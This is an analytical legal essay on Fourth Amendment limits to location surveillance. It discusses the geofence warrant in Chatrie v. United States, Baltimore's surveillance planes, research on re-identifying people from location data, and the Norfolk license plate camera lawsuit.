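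The result of Tokson's count depends on how one defines the mosaic theory. Tokson distinguished a weak form, in which a court asks how much information one kind of surveillance collects, from a strong form, in which it adds up everything the government knows about a person from every source. Under the strong form, looking at a man's utility bills might become a search if police already knew that he saw a podiatrist and ate pretzels. Tokson's count supports only the weak form, and he agreed with Kerr that courts should reject the strong one. The count therefore does little to resolve Kerr's puzzles about combining surveillance by different agencies or methods.

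*The Mosaic Theory's Two Steps*, a student note in the Texas Law Review, instead found in its survey of lower court decisions that many judges had taken up *Carpenter*'s concern with the kind of information police obtain. That focus allows a court to draw a clear line for a whole type of data without measuring the amount in each case. The Supreme Court took a similar approach to phone location data in 2026.

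### Nineteen phones near a bank

At about 4:50 p.m. on May 20, 2019, a man walked into a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia, and handed a teller a note demanding $100,000. When she said she did not have access to that much, he drew a gun, forced the manager to open a safe and left on foot with $195,000. The only leads police found came from witnesses and camera footage, which showed that he had come from the direction of a church next door and seemed to be talking on a cell phone.

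In June they obtained a geofence warrant, which orders a company to identify the phones that were near a given place at a given time. The warrant went to Google, whose Location History feature recorded where a user's phone was about every two minutes. Google combined GPS, Wi-Fi, Bluetooth and cell-site signals to locate the phone within about 20 meters, and could often estimate which floor of a building it was on. Once a user had switched the feature on, it kept running even if they deleted the app that had prompted them to do so. More than 500 million people had enabled it. Police began sending Google geofence warrants in 2016, and Google received 982 of them in 2018 and more than 11,000 in 2020.

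The police drew a circle around the credit union with a radius of 150 meters, which took in about 17 acres, including the church. They then narrowed down the phones in three steps:

| Step | Users | What Google gave the police |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19 | Locations inside the circle from 4:20 to 5:20 p.m., without names |
| 2 | 9 | Locations anywhere from 3:50 to 5:50 p.m., without names |
| 3 | 3 | Names, email addresses and phone numbers |

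One of the three was Okello Chatrie. His phone had entered the circle about ten minutes before the robbery and gone toward a residential area immediately afterwards. A federal grand jury charged him with robbery and firearms offenses. The trial judge thought the warrant plainly violated the Fourth Amendment but admitted the evidence because the officers had relied on the warrant in good faith. A panel of the Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled that there had been no search because Chatrie had voluntarily given Google two hours of data. When the full court reheard the case, its judges split seven to seven on that question and affirmed the conviction in one sentence.

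On June 29, 2026, six Supreme Court Justices agreed in *Chatrie v. United States* that the police had carried out a search. Justice Elena Kagan wrote for herself, Roberts, Sotomayor, Brett Kavanaugh and Ketanji Brown Jackson. Justice Neil Gorsuch agreed with the result for a different reason.

### Why two hours was enough

Kagan argued that every reason for protecting Carpenter's records applied at least as strongly to Location History. It was far more precise, and in two hours it could log 60 positions, about as many as Carpenter's phone companies collected in 14 hours. It also let police look back at a place, such as a crime scene, a protest march or a private home, as easily as at a person. And users treated the record as their own, like a diary, looking up a restaurant they had visited or correcting an entry.

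The government argued mainly that two hours was too short. It wanted what Kagan called a grace period, since *Carpenter* had left open the question of periods under seven days. It also said that brief records reveal little, because one stop at a doctor's office does not show why someone went. Kagan replied that some single trips are revealing enough, such as a visit to an abortion clinic or a criminal defense lawyer, and that a geofence lets police choose those places and see who turns up.

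Her broader answer was that the length of the record does not matter. "Where the Fourth Amendment applies, it applies", she wrote, whatever "the quality or quantity of information" the police obtain. An officer who opens a front door a crack and sees only a rug has still searched the house, and the agents in *Katz* recorded only 18 minutes of conversation.

These examples alone don't settle the matter, because the law already protected the house, and *Katz* protected the conversation for its own sake. *Knotts* had held that a driver's movements on public roads are unprotected, so Kagan had to show that phone location data belongs with houses and private calls. She distinguished *Knotts* because it concerned a crude beeper and a journey on public roads, while a phone also goes indoors. The Court had held in 1984 that monitoring a beeper inside a home was a search. The government conceded that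 following a phone into a home would "probably" be one too, but said that Chatrie had not gone home during the two hours. Kagan thought this concession defeated the government's argument, because police can't know what they will find before they look, and an act either is a search from the start or isn't one.

Kagan's best argument was that when officers can pick any two hours from a complete record of someone's movements, taking only a short extract is convenient for them but doesn't limit their power. She objected that the government has "a virtual panopticon", meaning a prison designed so that a guard can watch any inmate at any time. The government could answer that the police never saw Chatrie's other movements, but Kagan relied on what they could have seen. Rehnquist had also decided *Knotts* on what the police could have done, though he reached the opposite result.

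She also thought a grace period would be unworkable. If the limit were six hours, an officer might ask for 6 a.m. to noon and then for 12:30 to 6:30 p.m. If federal and state investigators worked on the same crime, each might claim six hours. Kerr had raised almost the same puzzles against the mosaic theory in 2012, but in *Chatrie* they counted against the government.

The majority also rejected the argument that Chatrie had chosen to share his location. Only about a third of Google account holders had enabled Location History, which the government took as proof that people can do without it. Kagan noted that Google prompted users repeatedly and warned Android users that their phones would not "work correctly" without the feature. Google's prompt omitted how often it would record them and that police might get the data. People have to opt in to almost everything on a smartphone, including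 email and photo storage, so a rule that removed protection from anything optional would leave little of a phone protected. The government had said at oral argument that the case would be "much closer" if 80 percent of active users had enabled the feature, but Kagan doubted that either a user or an officer could apply such a test in advance.

Her answer is persuasive about Google's prompts, but it doesn't explain where the third-party doctrine stops applying. If opting in no longer counts as sharing, it is hard to see why using a bank card does.

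### Property, history and the dissents

Gorsuch would abandon the *Katz* test. He complained that nobody knows whether it depends on the privacy people actually expect or the privacy they ought to expect, and that judges are badly placed to determine either. He also asked why following Chatrie digitally for two hours was a search when an officer tailing him for just as long would not have needed a warrant.

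Gorsuch preferred to ask whether the government had searched one of Chatrie's "effects", a word that in 1791 covered most personal property. Google's terms described the data as the user's information, and Chatrie could edit, export or delete it. Virginia law treated computer data as property. Gorsuch thought Chatrie still owned the data even though Google stored it, just as people who hand their keys to a valet still own the car. On this view, the government conducted a search when it compelled Google to go through Chatrie's data, and again when officers examined the results.

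Alito replied that even if Chatrie owned the files, he did not own the fact that he had been near a bank. Google had given the police a spreadsheet of such facts, not the files. In *Chatrie and the Supreme Court's Embrace of Privacy Doctrine* (Dorf on Law, 2026), Tokson pointed out that Gorsuch had proposed a similar approach in his *Carpenter* dissent and still had no other Justice's vote. *Chatrie* was a nearly ideal test case for that approach, because Google gave users unusual control over Location History. Tokson doubted that property law could protect most digital data, including web browsing records. Gorsuch's approach would make it even harder to protect a driver from a police camera, because the driver owns the car but has no property right in the police department's photograph of it.

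Jackson, joined by Sotomayor, agreed with Kagan but would also have ruled the warrant invalid for at least the second and third steps. The warrant set no criteria for how officers would "attempt to narrow down the list" and did not require them to go back to the magistrate. The police asked Google for further data on all 19 phones, then cut the number to nine because Google insisted. For three of the nine, the data showed trips to or from homes, a school and a hospital.

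Alito dissented, joined in different parts by Justices Clarence Thomas and Amy Coney Barrett. He objected that the ruling was advisory, because Chatrie would almost certainly lose under the good-faith exception, which the Court had refused to review. He also objected that the procedure was obsolete, since Google had begun storing Location History on users' own devices in July 2025 and had told the Court that it could no longer answer such warrants. Kagan replied that the appeals court could reconsider good faith, and that the decision creating the exception had allowed courts to settle the constitutional question first, partly to guide the police. Without that option, courts could keep excusing police for relying on uncertain law without ever settling it, which is close to what Tokson had found after *Carpenter*.

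On the merits, Alito thought the case differed from *Carpenter* in every way that mattered. The police had obtained two hours of data instead of months, mostly about a public place, from a service that Chatrie could have left turned off. Kagan accused him of repeatedly citing the 127 days in *Carpenter* to make the difference look larger, when the Court had drawn its line at seven days.

Alito had relied on a distinction between short and long tracking when he argued in *Jones* that weeks of GPS tracking was a search, and he objected in part that the *Chatrie* majority had dropped it. He also repeated Kennedy's objection, asking whether police would now need a warrant for someone's Amazon purchases, Google searches or Venmo payments, all of which can reveal as much as location data. The majority had confined its holding to location, but he predicted that this limit would disappear as quickly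 as *Carpenter*'s had. Kagan offered no principle that would answer his examples.

Barrett wrote one paragraph, saying she had "no quarrel with" *Carpenter* but thought Chatrie had voluntarily told Google about his public movements. Her vote and Kavanaugh's show how firmly the Court now accepts the 2018 ruling, which was decided by a single vote. In Stanford Law School's *Stanford's Orin Kerr on Court's Decision Requiring Warrant for Google Location Data*, Kerr called *Chatrie* surprising and said people may now have more constitutional privacy on their phones than in their homes.

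### What a warrant can authorize

The ruling that the police had carried out a search did not by itself make their conduct unlawful, because they had a warrant. The Court sent the case back to the Fourth Circuit to decide whether each of the three steps met the requirements of probable cause and particularity, meaning that the warrant must describe closely enough what police may search. The Fourth Circuit may also reconsider whether the officers acted in good faith. Alito noted that the evidence Chatrie wants excluded could include a gun matching the robber's, nearly $100,000 in bands signed by the teller, and a confession.

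Chatrie argues that the first step resembled a general warrant, the open-ended permission to search that the Fourth Amendment was written to prevent. Police had reason to think the robber's phone was inside the circle, but no reason to suspect any particular person there. The government answers that there was good reason to believe Google held information that would help solve the crime, and that the warrant asked for specific information.

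Much depends on what the police searched. Google kept Location History for all its users in one central store. If querying that store searches everyone in it, the police could never show probable cause for all those hundreds of millions of people. If only the matching records count, the police searched 19 users, and a court can ask whether the time and area were narrow enough. Kerr, who has written an article on the problem, notes in *Final Version, "Data Scanning and the Fourth Amendment"* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026) that courts have divided over it, and that it also arises with tower dumps and with warrants for everyone who searched for a certain keyword.

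*Chatrie* makes the question more pressing for tower dumps. In *Carpenter*, Roberts declined to say whether they were searches, but Kagan's holding in *Chatrie* covers historical phone location data, "Location History as much as CSLI", however short the period. That seems to include a list of the phones connected to a cell site during a robbery. Police can no longer safely assume that they may get such a list without a warrant, and they don't know how a judge should write a valid warrant for it.

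### Whether the mosaic theory survives

Lawyers have drawn opposite conclusions about the mosaic theory. The law firm Stevens & Lee's *Chatrie and the Future of Digital Privacy* suggested that the ruling may end the theory in practice, because if two hours of data is already a search, courts do not need to ask how many days add up to one. Others see the ruling as protection against the surveillance that the theory's supporters feared. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, called geofence warrants "dragnet surveillance" in *Victory! Supreme Court Says Constitution Protects People's Location Data* (2026), and NACDL, a defense lawyers' association, advised its members that the ruling's principles reach well beyond geofences.

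Stevens & Lee are right about phone location records. The majority adopted the kind of all-or-nothing rule that Kerr recommended in 2012, although he would have left this data unprotected. It also came close to Gray and Citron's proposal to regulate a technology by its capacity for surveillance. A judge deciding whether police searched a phone's location history no longer needs to count days or combine the work of two agencies.

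The majority still needs the mosaic theory's central claim, that a series of acts can be a search when no single act is. Kagan relied on the expectation of privacy in the whole of a person's movements, which Roberts had taken from the *Jones* concurrences. Without it, she could not easily explain why the law protects a phone's record of a drive that anyone on the road could have watched. In effect, the Court used the theory to decide that a type of data deserves protection, and then stopped measuring how much of that data the police took. Courts may still need the theory for data that the Supreme Court has not classified.

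The claim that the ruling guards against dragnets is also partly right. Kagan worried about police watching "any number of people in any number of places", a concern that had carried almost no weight in the decisions Tokson counted. But the Court required the police to justify geofences and did not forbid them. It left open, among other questions, whether one warrant can cover 18 bystanders along with a robber. The bystanders are unlikely to bring a challenge, for the same reason as drivers whose plate checks turn up nothing.

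The law professor Daniel Solove, writing on TeachPrivacy, reads the decision as confirming that people can keep a reasonable expectation of privacy in public. That is true of phone records, but Kagan also distinguished *Knotts* on the separate ground that it involved public roads, and she did not withdraw Roberts's sentence about security cameras.

Both sides can therefore cite *Chatrie* in a license plate reader case. A defendant can argue that one query of a huge location database is a search, however little it returns. A prosecutor can reply that cameras on public roads record only what *Knotts* left unprotected, and that if quantity is irrelevant, a thousand unprotected sightings are no different from one. The quantity argument is the weaker of the two, because the Court in *Chatrie* relied on two cases in which the total amount of data mattered. A better argument for the prosecutor is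 that Google recorded a phone's location every two minutes, indoors and out, while a plate camera records a car only when it passes. A court would then have to decide how much such scattered sightings reveal.

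## Baltimore's surveillance plane and what scattered sightings reveal

A federal appeals court faced a similar problem in 2021, when it ruled on police planes that had photographed Baltimore every second, but only by day and in good weather. Police could follow anyone outdoors until sunset, then lost track of them. The judges had to decide whether this interrupted record was more like a phone company's location log or an officer's glimpse of a passing car.

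### One pixel per person

In 2016 the Baltimore police had an Ohio company, Persistent Surveillance Systems, photograph the city from planes without telling the public. They stopped after a news report caused an outcry. In December 2019 the police commissioner announced a six-month trial of the same kind of surveillance, funded by a private foundation. The planes flew from May to October 2020.

Each plane carried an array of cameras, and software joined their pictures into one image of about 32 square miles every second. The plan was to cover about 90 percent of the city for about 12 hours a day. The contract ruled out night flights and limited the resolution to about one pixel per person, although the equipment could have done more. The city asked the Policing Project (2020), a center at New York University's law school, to audit the trial. The auditors found that a pixel covered about 1.45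 square feet of ground and that a car took up 15 to 20 pixels. Analysts could sometimes tell a car's color, but they could mistake a person standing still for a bush, and they could not read license plates or see faces.

Detectives could request help with murders and attempted murders, shootings with injuries, armed robberies and carjackings. One of the company's trackers would find a dot at the crime scene, click on it, move the picture forward or back by one second, and click again. Tracing one hour of movement took at least two hours.

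Police got the names from equipment on the ground. The software showed exactly when a dot passed one of the city's street cameras or license plate readers, so detectives did not have to watch hours of video. In one case, analysts followed a suspect past a shop's camera, and detectives ran his face from that footage through facial recognition software and arrested him. Detectives could also start with a known car, look it up in the plate reader database, and tell the analysts when and where to begin following it.

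With this help, the analysts could find a car again after a night or even several days. One report follows a car on July 17, 18 and 22 and lists 11 places where it stopped, although the planes had taken no usable pictures on the three days in between. In another case, the police asked the analysts to watch the home of a suspect's mother and trace the cars that came and went. The auditors concluded that the contract did not allow such requests, because the tracking did not begin at a crime scene. The company limited each multi-day request to four days, to stay under the seven-day figure in *Carpenter*.

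The police had told the courts that they would delete most of the pictures after 45 days. In practice, if a detective's request turned up relevant pictures from a given day, the company kept all of that day's pictures indefinitely, and this happened on most days. A new mayor who opposed the program took office in December 2020, and early in 2021 the police and the company deleted all but 14.2 percent of the images, keeping about 950,000 connected with some 200 cases. In a preliminary report, the research organization RAND (2021) linked the program to a slight rise in the share of serious crimes that police solved, but drew no conclusion about whether it worked.

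### What the police could deduce

Community activists sued the police department before the planes took off. One of them, Erricka Bridgeford, visits the scenes of shootings as soon as she can, so the planes were likely to record her. The trial judge refused to stop the program, reasoning that the pictures showed only anonymous dots and that the nightly gaps would prevent the police from following anyone for several days. A three-judge appeals panel agreed, two to one, partly because it understood that no track could last longer than twelve hours. The Policing Project then told the court that this understanding was wrong and that it had warned the city's lawyers before the hearing.

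The full Fourth Circuit reversed the decision by eight votes to seven in *Leaders of a Beautiful Struggle v. Baltimore Police Department* (2021). Chief Judge Roger Gregory, writing for the majority, held that the police conducted a search when they accessed the aerial data, because the data let them "deduce from the whole of individuals' movements".

Gregory accepted that tracks often lasted only a few hours. But the records in the two Supreme Court cases had gaps too. The GPS device in *Jones* followed one car and recorded nothing when Jones walked, and Carpenter's phone records gave only his approximate location. In both cases the police could work out what was missing. Gregory thought the police could do the same in Baltimore, because most people travel by day and start and end most days at home. If analysts followed a dot from a shooting to a house where it stayed, they could find that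 house in other pictures and trace whoever left it.

Gregory also cited a study of phone records, *Unique in the Crowd*, which found that four points were enough to single out 95 percent of people. The trial judge had set the study aside because it was not about aerial pictures. Gregory replied that it made no difference whether a point came from a phone or a plane. Unlike the researchers, who started with random points, detectives know about the crime and can consult plate readers and police files.

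The trial judge had objected that this combined several tools to turn them into a search, much as Kerr complains about the mosaic theory. Gregory answered that accessing the aerial data was by itself the search, and that the other tools mattered only because they showed what the data could reveal. Roberts reasoned the same way in *Carpenter* when he wrote that the police could deduce Carpenter's movements from his phone records "in combination with other information".

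With this answer, Gregory avoided adding up days of different kinds of surveillance, which Kerr thought courts could not do coherently. But the answer makes the legal status of one tool depend on which others the police own. The same pictures would reveal much less in a town without street cameras or plate readers, and Gregory did not say whether the police there would need a warrant.

He distinguished the planes from a camera on a pole, which generally records single trips past one place. The activists objected to "a retrospective database of everyone's movements across the city". A plate reader is fixed like a pole camera but feeds a database, so both sides could use this passage when drivers later challenged plate readers in Norfolk, Virginia.

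### The dissent

All seven dissenting judges thought the case was moot because the city had cancelled the program and deleted most of the pictures. Only five also joined the part of Judge J. Harvie Wilkinson's opinion that defended the program as constitutional. Judge Albert Diaz said the constitutional question was close.

Wilkinson complained that the majority had replaced the trial judge's findings with its own "common sense" and a study of a different technology, on a record of less than 100 pages. He also cited Supreme Court rulings that allowed the police to photograph a private yard from a plane at 1,000 feet, and found it strange that a person who appeared as a dot on a public street should have more protection than the yard. He compared the program to roadside checkpoints for drunk drivers, which the Court had allowed although the police stop drivers there without suspicion. Baltimore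 had 335 murders in 2020, and he thought that solving them was at least as urgent as stopping drunk drivers.

He also warned that the ruling could push cities toward worse surveillance. Chicago's police had at least 35,000 cameras on the ground and could follow a car across the city by entering its plate number. But the majority had not approved Chicago's system, and Gregory's reasoning about databases could apply to it too.

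The audit contradicts Wilkinson on the facts, since analysts had followed a car over three separate days. He was right, however, that the audit was not in the trial record, and Gregory said he did not rely on it. Oddly, the case depended on what the program could do, but the best evidence about it played no official part.

Wilkinson's point about labor is harder to dismiss. In *Carpenter*, Roberts stressed how cheap and easy phone tracking was, but in Baltimore a person had to click through every second. The Policing Project reported that trackers earned about $12 to $17 an hour, and tracking an hour of someone's movements cost roughly $24 to $34 in wages. That is about a tenth of Bankston and Soltani's estimate for a team of officers in cars, close to the tenfold drop they proposed as a legal threshold, though it leaves out the cost of the planes. Software that followed the dots automatically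 in the same pictures would remove most of the wage cost.

### How four points single out one person

In *Unique in the Crowd* (2013), the study that Gregory cited, Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye and colleagues analyzed 15 months of phone records, without names, for about 1.5 million people. Each record gave the hour and the antenna, which could be 0.15 kilometers from the phone in a city and 15 kilometers in the countryside. The researchers drew a few of these points at random from one person's records and checked whether anyone else in the dataset had all of them. If no one did, the points singled that person out. The share of people singled out in this way, which they called "unicity", was 95 percent with four points.

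A made-up example shows why so few points are enough. Suppose a database covers 100,000 people, and any one point, such as being near the main station between 8 and 9 on Monday morning, fits 2 percent of them. The first point leaves 2,000 people. If the points are unrelated to one another, the second fits 2 percent of those 2,000, which leaves 40. After a third point, fewer than one stranger matches on average, and after a fourth the chance that any stranger does is about one in 60. In general, if the points are unrelated and each fits a share *p* of *N* people, about *N* × *p*ᵏ strangers will match *k* points.

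Real location points are rarely so independent. Someone who is at the station at 8 on Monday is probably there at 8 on Tuesday too, so a second sighting there rules out few people, while a sighting at a dentist across town rules out far more.

Some researchers objected that the 95 percent came from a small dataset, and that people would blend into the crowd in a whole country's records. In the example, a population ten times larger contains ten times as many matching strangers, but one more independent point cuts the number by a factor of fifty. Farzanehfar, Houssiau and de Montjoye (2021), in *The risk of re-identification remains high even in country-scale location datasets*, tested the objection on three months of phone records for a million people. Two points singled out 69 percent of them, three points 93 percent and four points 98 percent. Their model predicted that four points would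 still single out 93 percent in a population of 60 million. They also proved that, in any dataset meeting a few assumptions, four points single out at least 22 percent of people and five points at least 87 percent.

The privacy researcher Khaled El Emam had instead estimated that four points would single out about 1 percent of people in a dataset of some 20 million. His method assumed that everyone who was not unique matched exactly one other person in the data. Farzanehfar and colleagues showed that this assumption always produces the lowest possible estimate. When they applied his method to 200,000 people from their own dataset, it predicted that two points would single out 30 percent of the full million, but the true figure was about 70 percent. De Montjoye was defending his own earlier result, but the comparison used real records.

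*How Tough Is Location Anonymization?* (2025) reports similar results for 100,000 people in Japan. One point singled out about 13 percent of them, two points about 97 percent and three points nearly everyone.

People are harder to single out when their records are sparse. In *Re-Identification Risk versus Data Utility for Aggregated Mobility Research* (2015), a study of phone data from Shenzhen, China, four points were enough to single out nearly 75 percent of people, and adding more points never raised the share much above 80 percent. Only 37 percent of Shenzhen's phone users called often, compared with 80 percent in a dataset from the United States, and people who seldom call leave few points to match. Farzanehfar and colleagues note that the risk of re-identification falls only slowly as location data become less precise.

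### From a unique record to a name

Singling out a record does not tell anyone whose it is. Gregory's footnote on the study said that 95 percent of phone owners "could be identified", which went further than what the study tested. The researchers took the points from the same dataset and did not look up any names. To find a particular person's record, a stranger would need to learn the points from somewhere else, such as the person's dated posts or receipts. The record would then show the rest of that person's movements.

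Turning movements into a name without such help is harder. *Agentic AI-Powered Re-Identification* (2026) describes a 2007 experiment by Krumm, who took two weeks of GPS data from 172 drivers, estimated where each one lived and looked up the addresses in a free online phone directory. He named about 5 percent, or roughly nine people. Doing this on a large scale has traditionally required technical skill, which AI agents may now supply.

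Police are in a much better position than Krumm was, because they have vehicle registrations, cameras and witnesses. With a plate reader they hardly need the last step, since the plate leads to the registered owner. Plate readers plainly identify drivers, so the research on anonymous records adds little on that question. A court considering plate readers needs to know how much scattered sightings of a named person reveal about that person's life.

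*When Enough is Enough* (2014), by Steven Bellovin, Renée Hutchins and two colleagues, addresses this using research in machine learning, in which programs find patterns in data and use them to make predictions. Researchers had estimated people's sex, age, occupation and marital status from location histories, and had predicted where they would go next. More days of data generally improved the predictions, but sometimes in jumps. In one study, guesses about people's ethnicity from phone data hardly improved for five weeks, then became much more accurate, and jumped again after 28 weeks. Guesses about the identity of someone's partner improved sharply after five days.

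Bellovin and colleagues proposed that the police should need a warrant once they collect enough data for predictions to pass a chosen level of accuracy. This answers Scalia's question in *Jones* about why four weeks of tracking was too long, because a judge could point to something that the police can learn in four weeks but not in four hours. The cutoff in days would still vary, because a person's partner and ethnicity become predictable after very different lengths of tracking, somebody has to choose the level of accuracy, and better software will need less data to reach that level.

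More data does not always mean more risk, either. *Investigating Vulnerabilities of GPS Trip Data to Trajectory-User Linking Attacks* (2025) tested whether a program could match unlabeled trips to the people who made them, and found no significant relationship between the number of trips someone had recorded and their risk of being matched. The test measured whether people could be identified, not what their trips revealed about their habits, but it suggests that a court should look at where sightings fall as well as how many there are. Two sightings outside a clinic can show much more than ten on the same commute, which may show only that someone has a job.

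## Norfolk's license plate cameras

In early 2025, police cameras in Norfolk, Virginia, photographed Lee Schmidt's car about 475 times in four and a half months and Crystal Arrington's about 325 times. The police did not suspect either driver of anything. Both had sued the city over its automated license plate readers (ALPRs), and in January 2026 a federal judge had to decide how much these scattered sightings reveal.

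### From a passing car to a searchable record

Norfolk rents its cameras from Flock Safety, the leading license plate camera company. In the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia's *Opinion and Order* (2026), Judge Mark Davis describes cameras that stand on poles beside public roads and photograph nearly every car that passes in one direction, day and night. The two drivers' lawyers, Soyfer and Frommer (2026), put the share at 97 percent in *Opening Brief of Appellants*.

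AI software turns the picture of the plate into text. It also records the car's make, type and color, and distinctive features such as a roof rack or bumper stickers. Flock calls this description a Vehicle Fingerprint. Police can use it to search for a car when a witness noticed only the color and the roof rack, and to find pictures in which the software misread the plate.

The system uploads each picture to Flock's servers with the time and place. If the plate is on a hotlist, officers receive an alert. They can also make their own hotlists, for example to find a missing person's car. Whether or not a plate matches, the sighting stays in the database, where any authorized officer can find it later through a historical query. The officer enters all or part of a plate number or a description of the car, or asks for everything one camera photographed during a given period.

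Soyfer and Frommer add that the software can plot a car's sightings on a map. Flock charges extra for tools that find cars repeatedly passing the same cameras at about the same times, or that estimate which way a car went after passing a camera.

Flock's customers can share their data with each other. The Norfolk police can search 43 cameras in the city that belong to others, in addition to their own. The city's public housing authority, a university and some Home Depot and Lowe's stores have shared theirs. Norfolk used to share its own data with hundreds of police agencies, but since July 2025 a Virginia law has limited this to agencies in the state. The same law cut the retention period from 30 days to 21. The system generally deletes a sighting after that, but the police can keep it longer if an officer has downloaded it.

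Flock's cameras are in more than 5,000 American cities and towns, according to an advocacy group cited in Law Street Media's *Federal Courts Emerge as New Battleground*. The company advertises that its network produces over 20 billion data points a month, or about 7,700 a second. The mapping project DeFlock has cataloged more than 100 local governments that paused or ended their contracts, according to a Wired item listed in Crow's Nest's *Norfolk police misused Flock camera system* (2026).

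Norfolk's cameras recorded passing vehicles about 41 million times in 29 days in the spring of 2025, or 1.4 million times a day. Keeley, the officer in *Ellison*, could have typed in 480 plates in a shift, so matching the cameras would take nearly 3,000 officers working a shift at that rate every day. Norfolk pays $2,500 a year for each camera, which comes to less than a tenth of a cent per sighting.

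### What the police gain

Norfolk police have used the system to find stolen cars, missing people and vehicles that witnesses saw leaving violent crimes. In one state court hearing, an officer testified that he had used the sightings to reconstruct a suspect's route and show that it differed from the one the suspect had claimed. In another case, officers used the plate readers to track a suspect's car to a neighborhood, then checked nearby video and found the suspect in a house there. The public broadcaster WHRO (2026) reported that police officials also credit the cameras with lowering homicide rates.

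These examples show that the cameras sometimes help, but not how often. Neither Davis nor the drivers' lawyers gave a number of crimes solved. A fall in homicides would be weak evidence that the cameras work, because many other things affect the homicide rate. The city also chose camera sites partly for their high rates of violent crime, and areas at their worst often improve whatever the police do. A better test would compare the share of similar crimes that police solved in places with and without cameras, ideally with the camera sites chosen at random.

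Such a test would need to count alerts and queries separately, because they require different amounts of data. To find a stolen car, the software only has to compare each plate with a list, and it could delete those that don't match within seconds. Only historical queries require the police to keep everyone's sightings, so the database has to be justified by the crimes that police solved by searching it. Whether to keep sightings for 21 days instead of three would depend on how old the useful ones were.

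### Two drivers sue

Schmidt is a Navy veteran who lives in Norfolk. Arrington lives in neighboring Portsmouth, runs a home healthcare business and often drives elderly clients to appointments in Norfolk. The Institute for Justice, a libertarian law firm, filed their complaint against the city and its police chief, Mark Talbot, in October 2024. Schmidt and Arrington wanted a court order against the program. Unlike Jones, Carpenter and Chatrie, they faced no criminal charges and had no evidence to suppress.

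In 2022 the city planned for 20 cameras. By January 2023 it had contracted for 172, and it later added four more. A police captain chose intersections using maps of violent crime and emergency calls, and tried to leave suspects no way around the cameras. Talbot told the city council that drivers would find it hard to go far "without running into a camera".

In February 2025 Davis refused to dismiss the case because the complaint, if true, plausibly described a search. Flock then asked to join the lawsuit, and Davis denied the request in May, according to the docket in Wagh's *Schmidt v. City of Norfolk* (2025). After exchanging evidence, both sides asked for summary judgment, which lets a judge rule without a trial when the important facts are not in dispute.

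The city first argued that the drivers had no standing to sue because the program had not injured them. Davis ruled that Schmidt and Arrington could challenge the taking and storing of pictures, since the cameras photographed their cars whenever they passed. But they could not challenge the queries, because no officer had ever queried their plates apart from the lawsuit, and they did not expect one to.

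This hurt their case, because the courts in *Carpenter* and the Baltimore case had found that the search occurred when police got access to the records. The city argued that pictures nobody looks at do not track anyone. Davis thought the city would "surely prevail" if that argument was sound, but he did not decide whether it was.

Soyfer and Frommer object that on this reasoning the government could record every phone call in the country, as long as it got a warrant before listening. The comparison exposes a weakness in the city's position, but it is inexact because recording one private call is already a search, while the two drivers accept that photographing one license plate is not. The drivers have to show that storing many lawful pictures becomes a search even if no one puts one driver's pictures together.

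### "Not today"

Davis ruled for the city in a 51-page opinion on January 27, 2026. He accepted that license plate readers could become intrusive enough to violate the Fourth Amendment. He could not say in general when that would happen, but for Norfolk his answer was "not today".

He started from the rule in *Knotts* that trips on public roads are unprotected. In his view, this changes only when surveillance catalogs "the whole, or nearly the whole" of a person's movements. Norfolk's 176 cameras stand in 75 clusters, some with four cameras at one intersection to cover every direction. The city covers 66 square miles and has about 1,700 miles of road, and the cameras do not track cars between clusters.

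Davis compared this with the Baltimore planes. He imagined laying a black sheet of paper with 75 or 176 holes over every aerial picture of that city, so that an analyst could see only what passed under the holes. On days with more than one sighting of a plaintiff's car, the sightings were on average 45 to 50 minutes apart. The average distance between them was 3.5 miles for Schmidt and 2.5 for Arrington. Their cars were among the 5 percent that the cameras recorded most often, so the police had much less data on most drivers.

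The drivers relied on Gregory's argument in the Baltimore case that police can fill gaps with other information. Davis replied that the more detective work it takes to fill the gaps, the less the cameras can be said to have recorded the journey. He thought the planes had captured everyone's movements outdoors and left police mainly to work out who each dot was. In Norfolk, by contrast, the plate leads police to the car's owner, but the cameras miss most of the car's movements.

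Davis conceded that a camera beside a church would show which cars go there every week. But a single police camera on a pole outside the church would reveal the same thing, and courts allow those. He wrote that the judges in *Carpenter* and the Baltimore case were troubled by the tracking of all or nearly all of someone's travels.

He also treated Virginia's new law as some evidence of what the public considers reasonable, since elected legislators had limited the system without banning it. This is a weak reason, because people who worry about the cameras would also support a law that restricts them. He partly acknowledged the weakness by adding that courts must still check the limits for themselves.

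### How many points a day

Davis wrote that there is no fixed number at which data points become too many, but numbers played a large part in his reasoning. The cameras had recorded a full plate match for the plaintiffs' cars two to three times a day on average. Carpenter's phone companies had recorded 101 points a day, which Davis put at 30 to 50 times as many. Google's Location History, at the center of *Chatrie*, recorded a position about every two minutes, which would be up to 720 a day, or 240 to 360 times as many as in Norfolk.

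| Record | Points a day | Period | Points in total | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norfolk's plate readers | 2 to 3 | 21 days | about 40 to 60 | 75 places on public roads |
| Phone records in *Carpenter* | 101 | 129 days | 12,898 | Wherever the phone went, to within one-eighth to four square miles |
| Google data in *Chatrie* | up to 720 | 2 hours | up to 60 | Wherever the phone went, to within about 20 meters |

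A query for either plaintiff's car would return about as many location points as Google could have recorded for one phone in two hours. Five months after Davis's ruling, the Supreme Court held that obtaining those two hours of data was a search. The two records still differ in kind, since two hours of Google data can show that someone went into a clinic, while three weeks of plate sightings can show that a car passes the same corner every Sunday morning.

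Soyfer and Frommer argue that counting points per day is unfair, because people drive for only about an hour a day and the cameras cannot record a parked car. Carpenter's 101 points a day come to 4.2 an hour. On about three-quarters of the days when Norfolk's cameras recorded Schmidt or Arrington at all, they did so three or more times, which the lawyers say is roughly the same rate for an hour of driving.

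They apply the same reasoning to the long gaps between sightings. Suppose cameras record a commuter twice on the way to work, 15 minutes apart, and eight and a half hours later record the same commuter twice on the way home, also 15 minutes apart. The average gap is three hours. If only the time on the road counts, the average is 15 minutes.

This explains why the average gap in Norfolk looks so long, but the comparison with phones is uneven because the lawyers divide the sightings by the hours of driving and the phone's location points by all 24 hours. A phone that stays in one place for eight hours keeps recording its location, which helps police infer where its owner works or sleeps. Plate readers never record the parking space, so their data can be as detailed as a phone's about the route but much less detailed about the destination.

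The result also depends on which cameras a court counts. Davis's figures cover only the city's own cameras. Soyfer and Frommer write that Flock cameras across the region recorded Arrington's car at least 849 times in the same period, compared with 325 times in Norfolk. She lives outside the city, so the shared network collects much more data about her than Norfolk's cameras do.

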